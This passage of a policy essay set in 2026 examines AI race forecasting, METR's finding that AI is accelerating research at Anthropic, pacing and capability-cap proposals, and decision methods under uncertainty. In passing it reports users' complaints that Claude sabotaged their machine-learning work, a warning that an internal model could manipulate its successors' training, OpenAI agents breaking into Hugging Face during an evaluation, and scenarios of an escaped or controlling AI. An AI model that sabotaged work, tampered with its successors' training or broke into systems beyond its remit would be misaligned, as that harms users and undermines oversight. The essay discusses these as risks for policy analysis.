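A developer can also keep its best model for its own staff, as the fictional company OpenBrain does for much of *AI 2027*. The public then can't misuse the model and rivals can't study it, but the staff can still use it for research, including on safety. Anthropic came close to this between February and June 2026, when the only outsiders with access to Mythos were its partners in cyber defence.

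A company can get a similar effect by releasing a weakened version. Pearl reports that after users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning work, Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company had limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2. If a developer's own researchers have a version without such limits, outsiders can no longer tell from its public models how fast it can improve its AI.

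Suppose a company is half a year ahead of its rivals and a private model doubles the speed of its research. After a year it has made two years of ordinary progress and its rivals one, so its lead has grown from six months to a year and a half. Outsiders who test only released models would see nothing unusual until the company released its next one, and then people would face the sudden jump that gradual release is meant to prevent. The company might also decide that it no longer needed to release anything, though a company that relies on customers and shareholders to pay for its chips could not keep that up for long.

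A model that is kept inside the company can still cause harm. Anthropic warns in its new policy that a model with wide access to the company's systems could manipulate how its successors are trained. Spies could also steal the weights. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security as "currently not possible". A developer that relies on secrecy may therefore lack the security it needs, and a theft would give the model to the rival the developer most wanted to keep it from, without any of the benefits of a public release.

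Outsiders will find it hard to check any of this. Anthropic's risk reports will cover internal models that it considers significantly more dangerous than its public ones. But the company makes that judgement itself, and independent experts have to review a report only in narrow circumstances. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could measure the gap between the models the company uses and those it sells, and a government that learned the gap was widening would have some warning before the next release.

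## Why foresight weakens when technology changes fast

To predict how an AI race will end, people have to assume that some present conditions will last, such as a growth rate, a rival's motives or the current state of science. The faster the technology changes, the sooner each of these assumptions goes out of date. They fail for different reasons, so correcting one kind of error may not correct another.

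### Small errors that compound

Suppose one analyst expects a quantity to triple every year and another expects it to quadruple. Their forecasts differ by a third after one year and about 18-fold after ten ((4/3)¹⁰). If they had instead expected growth of 3 and 4 per cent a year, their forecasts would differ by only 10 per cent after ten years.

Real growth rates in AI differ by more than that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If both rates held, the growth rate of their combined revenue would rise towards tenfold because Anthropic would make up a growing share of the total. Someone who saw only the total would think the industry was accelerating, even though neither company had sped up.

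Analysts also estimate different rates of AI progress from similar data. The length of task that AI can complete used to double about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* now puts the doubling time at four months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at 3.5 months for recent models. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 116-fold if it doubled every 3.5 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several accelerating curves fit past data about equally well on three measures of AI ability, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

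One remedy is to forecast when a quantity will reach a given level instead of how large it will be on a given date. A thousandfold increase takes 6.3 years at threefold annual growth and 5.0 years at fourfold, so the two analysts' dates differ by only about 16 months. A power company could tolerate that error, but it matters more in a race, because 16 months is about five times the lead that closed models had over open-weight ones in December 2026.

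### When AI speeds up AI research

When AI does part of the research that improves AI, progress changes the rate of further progress. Using the wrong growth rate then makes a forecast less accurate than it would if the true rate were constant. The Centre for Future Generations cites feedback from AI progress to AI research as one reason historical analogies and long-range scenarios work less well for AI.

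The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

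The main public measure used here is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. AI still cannot make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described signs that it soon might.

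*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If each contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't increase, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that doubling the pace now requires about a tenfold speed-up in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report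 a speed-up of about twelvefold. If they are right, and the same figure applies to coding, Kokotajlo's formula would put full coding automation about four months away instead of 21.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly further discoveries get harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year and each completed step doubles the speed of research:

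| How much harder each step is than the last | Second step takes | First four steps take |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | 6 months | 1.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 2.7 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 4 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 5.8 years |

Progress accelerates in the first two cases, stays steady in the third and slows down in the fourth, but all four look the same during the first year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year is a short period for judging where progress will end up.

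The main reply is that AI has improved mostly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. But much of the work of improving a model has checkable results, such as whether a change improves performance for the same computing power. Agents could therefore speed up that work even if they can't write a good paper.

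### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The public cannot see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or its details about bottlenecks, which would distinguish the rows of the table above, and so has to rely on METR's judgement about them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

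A company's own summary can also leave out a lot. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but its readers could not have known how close the estimated speedup was to a factor of 2.

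Outsiders had the same difficulty with an earlier jump in ability. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that human research had caused the gains it could identify. Anthropic also admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", so anyone trying to date the start of the feedback had to take the company's word.

Mowshowitz answers that secrecy hid less than people think, because employees of AI companies had been warning for months that progress was accelerating. This is fair, but outsiders had no good way to tell an informed warning from salesmanship. Insiders are uncertain too. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Embedded evaluators can narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, but they cannot close it as long as publishing the evidence would help rivals catch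 up.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Even full access to every laboratory's files would not reveal what its researchers have yet to discover. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper turned this point into a general argument against predicting history, and the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his reasoning. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

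One example from AI is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index of AI capabilities to April 2024, roughly when these models emerged. A forecaster with perfect data up to 2023 could have extended the old trend correctly and still been wrong about the next two years.

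Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what we don't know yet, then of course we don't know it, but this doesn't prove that people will discover anything important. It also doesn't rule out knowing some things about the future. Early in the twentieth century, people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Similarly, the LEAP panel could estimate AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem without knowing how a proof would work.

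Popper's argument is therefore weaker against predictions that somebody will solve a problem than against predictions of outcomes that depend on what the solution is. For example, whether a pacing treaty lasts could depend on whether researchers find a cheap way to verify what a data centre is doing, and we can't predict that by extrapolating trends. The problem would also apply to AI forecasters, because Popper claimed to have proved that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results.

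His argument still allows conditional social predictions, such as an economist's claim about what will follow from a shortage. The game models of an AI race make predictions of this kind, which can be useful even to someone who doesn't know when the conditions will hold.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI can change what happens, because governments and companies react to them. Regulators can take METR's finding as a warning, but rival developers can also take it as evidence that using AI to speed up research works. The Chicago scientists had the same worry about demonstrating the atomic bomb.

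A forecast that prompts action is also hard to score. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999. Few important systems failed, and people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

Sometimes no public forecast can be right. Suppose a government will regulate AI only if a trusted panel puts the chance of disaster above 25 per cent. That chance is 40 per cent without regulation and 10 per cent with it. If the panel announces 40 per cent, the government acts and the chance falls to 10 per cent. If it announces 10 per cent, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 40 per cent.

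In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct if people's reaction varies continuously with the number announced. If the risk starts at 40 per cent and falls by half a point for each percentage point in the forecast, the panel can announce about 27 per cent and be right. Public forecasts therefore need not defeat themselves, but the panel has to know how people will react. It can more easily publish two conditional forecasts, 40 per cent without regulation and 10 per cent with it, but events can then test only one. If the government regulates and no disaster follows, critics can call the 40 per cent alarmist and nobody can prove them wrong.

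### Forecasters with something to gain

AI companies can gain from sounding urgent when they want investment or government support, and from sounding calm when they want to avoid regulation. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast Anthropic sent the US government in March 2025, which said the company expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood's author was sceptical. That period has now begun, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the forecast look better for mathematics than for most other subjects.

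The same company can have both interests. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was below a factor of two. By early November, when it was about to sell shares, it said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. New evidence could explain the change, but an outsider could also have predicted it from the company's interests, so both statements are less informative than they would be from someone with nothing at stake.

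Independent evaluators have smaller conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. People who argue that AI will change society slowly may also have careers and reputations that depend on being right.

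A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has a motive to exaggerate. Readers can give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker's own interests, and ask for the data behind the rest. But Anthropic redacted the most important data in this case.

### Effects too distant to weigh

Someone who foresaw the next fifty years could still be unsure what to do, because most of a decision's effects may come later. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people can see only a tiny part of what their actions cause. Small acts change who has children and when, and so which people exist from then on. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler.

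The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The woman's descendants were as likely to prevent a great evil as to commit one, so the bandit should decide by the effects he can foresee. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this for simple cases but not when there are good reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions and no clear way to weigh them.

Publishing a powerful model's weights is plausibly a case where the long-run effects far outweigh the near-term benefit, but we can't tell whether they are good or bad. It helps outside safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but it also helps criminals and brings more developers into the race. Suppose the near-term benefit is worth 10, and reasonable estimates of the long-run effect run from −1,000 to +1,200. The total could then range from −990 to +1,210. Even if the near-term benefit were 100, we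 still wouldn't know whether to publish.

If later events tend to erase the differences people make, as in Tarsney's model, the range of possible long-run effects narrows and near-term effects count for more. AI that makes institutions permanent would keep that range wide. But some permanent outcomes are easy to rank, since few people would hesitate to choose a free society that can correct its mistakes over human extinction. We know more about which of these outcomes to want than about which present decisions make it more likely.

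### Predictions that hold up better

A forecast can be wrong about dates and quantities but still right about the direction of change. Threefold and fourfold growth lead to very different numbers, but with either, governments will face much more capable AI. The Chicago scientists correctly predicted that other countries would get the bomb, which mattered more than predicting the exact year.

Limits also help with forecasting, because they rule out some futures whatever the growth rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue of about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. If that revenue quadrupled every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy in about six years. If it tripled every year, it would do so in about seven and a half. Growth therefore has to slow before then unless AI makes the world economy grow enormously.

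Outsiders can often see incentives even when technical progress is secret. For example, a company whose AI speeds up research has a strong reason to use it for research, and outsiders can foresee this without knowing how large the speed-up is. Such predictions hold only while the incentives stay the same, so a treaty or a liability law that changes the incentives can make them wrong.

Arguments about stable end states depend even less on speed, because speeding everything up equally does not change how likely each permanent outcome is. But a discovery could still make an unstable outcome stable or create one that nobody had considered.

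### If society changes slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can manage without long-range predictions because AI will affect society slowly enough for them to adapt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. They expect transformative effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

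The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not developing it, which gives people many chances to intervene. It considers AI's capabilities easier to predict than its social effects, and recommends making society resilient to surprises. In response to a question from the *AI 2027* team, it predicts that 2027 will look much like 2025. It declines to describe the more distant future, because predicting electricity or computers would have been futile at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

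They point out that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. They also cite the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but AI was still marginal to most people's daily lives in September 2026, according to *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026).

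Events in 2026 have weakened the case for calm. In the follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near self-improving AI, but conceded that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. METR's assessment suggests that AI is already causing most of a large acceleration, though it does not show that developers have achieved self-improvement. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were taking self-improvement seriously and expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will limit the pace of social change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will take years unless somebody reforms them.

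theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI cannot yet do, and train on the recordings. If this worked, it would remove the delays caused by people learning to use AI. It would not remove legally required trials, or the time it takes to find out whether a drug harms patients after five years.

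A more serious problem for an AI race is that slow adoption protects people only when somebody has to adopt the technology before it can affect them. A developer that uses its own AI for research doesn't need to persuade any hospital or regulator, and METR found the acceleration in this kind of use. The target of a cyberattack doesn't have to adopt anything either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and air traffic control, a government might have only months to respond to a change inside one laboratory.

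## Choosing without a reliable forecast

A government with only months to respond must act even if forecasters disagree. It can start from its available policies and look for one that would have tolerable results whichever forecaster is right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND turned this idea into a procedure called *robust decision making*, which they set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

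### Looking for where a plan fails

In robust decision making, the analyst begins by listing several strategies and agreeing with the people in charge on what would count as failure. Probabilities come last, if they are used at all. A conventional analyst starts by estimating how likely each future is, then ranks the policies by their average results.

The next step is to list the uncertainties. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names three disagreements: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for more uneven gains, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible futures. If the analyst uses ranges instead of two answers, a computer can generate thousands. Regional planners in Sacramento, California, tested a transport plan against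 10,000 possible futures.

The analyst then simulates every strategy in every future and looks for what the failures have in common. Suppose a strategy fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and in 240 of those 300 a rival is less than three months behind and nobody can verify an agreement. These two conditions then cover 80 per cent of the failures. If both hold in 280 of the 1,000 futures, the strategy fails 86 per cent of the time when they do. The strategy's owners might respond by adding money for inspection equipment, then run the new version through the same futures to see where it does better and where it does worse. After a few rounds they choose a strategy that does tolerably in most futures, and they know in which futures it does badly.

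RAND researchers working with a water agency in southern California found that its plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, water imports shrank and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could watch for those changes without settling on a climate forecast.

Unlike water engineers, analysts of AI races have no simulation they trust. They can treat the choice of model as another uncertainty and test a policy in several models. Giving the loser of the race a larger stake is fairly robust by this test, but restricting computing power is not.

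### Three strategies and two futures

The scores in this table are invented. The hedge means moving at moderate speed while paying for safety research and inspection equipment. *Regret* is the gap between a strategy's score and the best score available in the same future.

| Strategy | Score if safety proves easy | Score if safety proves hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
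| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Verified slowdown | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Hedge | 85 | 45 | 15 | 15 |

*Minimax regret* means choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the hedge, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 30 for the slowdown and 60 for racing. Someone who cared only about the worst possible score would choose the slowdown, which never scores below 60.

Neither rule uses probabilities. If h is the chance that safety proves hard, the expected scores are 100 − 100h for racing, 70 − 10h for the slowdown and 85 − 40h for the hedge. Racing scores best when h is below 25 per cent, the slowdown when it is above 50 per cent, and the hedge in between. Two officials who put the chance at 30 and 45 per cent would therefore both choose the hedge, and do not need to settle their disagreement about the chance.

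The thresholds depend heavily on the scores. If racing scored −1,000 instead of 0 when safety was hard, as it might if the result were extinction, racing would be best only when h was below 1.4 per cent.

Minimax regret also has the flaw that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. A crash programme that scores 150 if safety is easy and −40 if it is hard would have a largest regret of 100, so the rule would reject it. But its score of 150 would raise the hedge's largest regret to 65 while racing's stayed at 60, so the rule would now pick racing. An adviser who wanted a race could get one by adding an option that nobody would take. Robust decision making partly avoids this because its users compare the full table of results instead of following one rule, but they still depend on whoever drew up the list of options.

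### Plans that change with the evidence

An *adaptive plan* specifies in advance what to watch (a *signpost*), which reading will prompt action (a *trigger*) and what the action will be. Under London's long-term flood plan, for example, the Environment Agency tracks sea-level rise and has to decide by about 2040 what will replace the Thames Barrier, so that the replacement can be ready by 2070.

AI allows much less time between the trigger and the harm. If a measure of danger doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the trigger has to be set at 1/2^(L/d) of the dangerous level. Political institutions respond slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A government that needs a year to pass a rule would have to act at about 30 per cent of the dangerous level if the measure doubled every seven months, and at an eighth if it doubled every four. At an eighth, the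 evidence will look thin and opponents will call the rule premature.

A trigger also needs a good test. Suppose a government starts with the hedge, and a test later indicates whether safety is easy or hard. If the test is right, the government speeds up and scores 95 in the easy future, or slows down and scores 55 in the hard one. If the test is wrong, it scores 75 in the easy future and 10 in the hard one. In the hard future, this plan beats the fixed hedge only if the test is right more than 78 per cent of the time. Most of the danger comes from speeding up when the test wrongly indicates that safety is easy, so a government should demand stronger evidence for speeding up than for slowing down.

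Anthropic's threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress is a trigger of this kind, and it applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended share filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

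Acting on expectations gains time, which is scarce when the measure doubles every few months. But outsiders cannot see what a company expects, so they could not have checked whether Anthropic should have made the declaration months earlier. A regulator or an embedded evaluator making that decision would have less to gain from choosing a convenient date.

### What each pacing proposal assumes

Between July and December 2026, proposals to slow AI development came from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, from Amodei, from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and from the AI Futures Project. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the ability to track and forecast its risks. The proposals all aim at restraint, but they require very different amounts of foresight.

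| Proposal | What somebody has to foresee |
|---|---|
| Build tools for pacing (employees) | That the world may want to slow down later |
| Let governments block dangerous models (Amodei) | How dangerous a particular model is |
| Make companies wait before a new model helps to build the next (Amodei) | That serious problems will show up during the wait |
| Stop at agreed capability levels until safeguards are ready (Altman and Brockman) | Which measure tracks the danger, and which safeguards the next level needs |
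| Pause and seek a deal with China (AI Futures Project) | That safety research needs many years, and that China will bargain |

The employees' open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can all sign such a letter. It also leaves the most undecided, since someone would still have to decide to use the tools.

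In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His essay of 30 November outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under this law, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

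The speed limit, the most original part, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Instead of predicting what the model will do, people would have to find out before the wait ends. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying a single question, and a study of that length would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

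*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost much.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model to estimate how long such measures would delay AI progress. If the 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities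 by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect on timing. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the model's inputs are partly judgement.

Lifland supports the wait but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is an adaptive plan, but its trigger for resuming is vague. General Groves took more than a year to accept that Germany was not racing, and Washington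 could take as long to decide whether China is racing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks "very small". In the invented table, someone who shares Amodei's confidence would put the chance that safety proves hard fairly low and choose the hedge or even the race, while someone who shares Lifland's view would lean towards the slowdown. Evidence about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe might narrow their disagreement, but more detail about waiting periods will not.

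### Limits on capability

The idea of capping AI capabilities was already spreading in October, when Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found people debating it at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. OpenAI backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay. The OpenAI piece proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on these limits among themselves.

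A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

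A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a single number that anyone can compute for every model on the same text.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks instead of for predicting text. The last objection is serious because a company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more dangerous, for example by making it better at hacking, without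 lowering its perplexity.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the extent that the proposed limits evolve and have no figures attached, so they don't forbid anything yet. They would mean more if somebody other than the companies decided when to raise them.

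Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on the Congress that meets in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the Democrats, who will control both houses, could pass a bill but may get an unfavorable response from the White House.

### Who gains from slowing down

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have also had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Karpf (2026) objects for a different reason in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's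 concern is genuine, but thinks the head of the company that is winning should not set the pace.

The plan's content partly answers Sacks's charge. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for careless harm even if they obeyed the regulations. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the reverse. The waiting period would also restrict the leading companies most, since they have the models that could speed up research. Compulsory audits are more open to the charge, because they cost a small developer a larger share of its income.

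None of this answers Karpf's objection, which does not depend on Amodei's motives. Companies know the most about the danger and have the most to gain from how governments describe it. Legislators can use Amodei's draft and still give the decisions to an agency that he does not influence and that has its own staff to read the evidence.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some strategists would prepare for shocks from AI without trying to change the pace of its development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting it. Its measures include making the AI industry harder to disrupt and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon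 Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes resilience a core part of a competitive national strategy, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because they expect AI to change society slowly.

Resilience requires the least foresight about timing. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off after any cyberattack, whether it comes in 2027 or 2040 and whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI. Resilience also doesn't require rivals to agree to anything.

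But resilience depends on people surviving each harm and learning from it. It would do little against a superintelligence that had taken control, or a government that had used one to stay in power permanently. Defenders also have to improve as fast as attackers do, which gets harder if AI research keeps accelerating. Resilience is therefore a good complement to pacing, but a substitute only for someone who thinks irreversible outcomes are very unlikely.

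### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that fear of sabotage can restrain the race. On their account, if one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, at first through cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since every state can expect this, all should be deterred from trying to build such an AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

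This requires no treaty or trust, but it does require a lot of foresight about a rival. A state has to recognise a bid for dominance in time, without mistaking ordinary research for one. If each year carried a 5 per cent chance that one side wrongly concluded the other was about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40 per cent. A state could also notice a real bid too late. Outsiders who tested only released models missed much of the acceleration at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service might miss it too.

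Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Assurances could make a lagging bloc less likely to attack, as some lagging blocs did in the Intelligence Rising games. But they work only if the rival believes them, and an AI leader would struggle to prove that it will not use a decisive advantage. Threats can also be combined with mutual restraint. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an agreement.

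### Which choices keep others open

There is a case for choosing a strategy that can still be changed when nobody can say which one is right. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a national strategy from RAND, called "Freedom of Action," that is built on this idea. The United States would spend money now on safety research, monitoring AI developers at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. The strategy's stated aims are to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. Those aims may conflict, and keeping options open only postpones the choice between them.

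Pursuing some options also makes others harder to take. If the United States prepares to sabotage Chinese data centres, it gains a way to stop a rival but may lose the trust it would need for a treaty. Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power likewise make it far more expensive for the company to stop developing AI, even if it concluded that nobody can build it safely.

A slowdown looks like the easiest choice to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights or be sure of switching off a superintelligence. A country can always start again after a slowdown, but that would not restore the lead it lost in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. Roussel and colleagues cite a reply from the American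 Enterprise Institute, which argued that a ban in one country would hand China an enormous advantage and pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence.

A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose a lead as short as those American developers had over each other in 2025, while a 14-day wait would use up much less of that lead. This may be why Amodei proposes the longer wait only as a law that applies to every company.

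The best preparations to make now are inexpensive, useful in many futures and slow to complete. Inspection equipment for data centres is one example, since a treaty, a national limit on the speed of AI development or a temporary pause could each require it. If a government ordered the equipment in January 2027 and engineers needed one to two years to develop it, it would arrive between January 2028 and January 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation, May 2028, falls within that period. To have the equipment in time, the government would have to order it before anyone could prove that it was needed.
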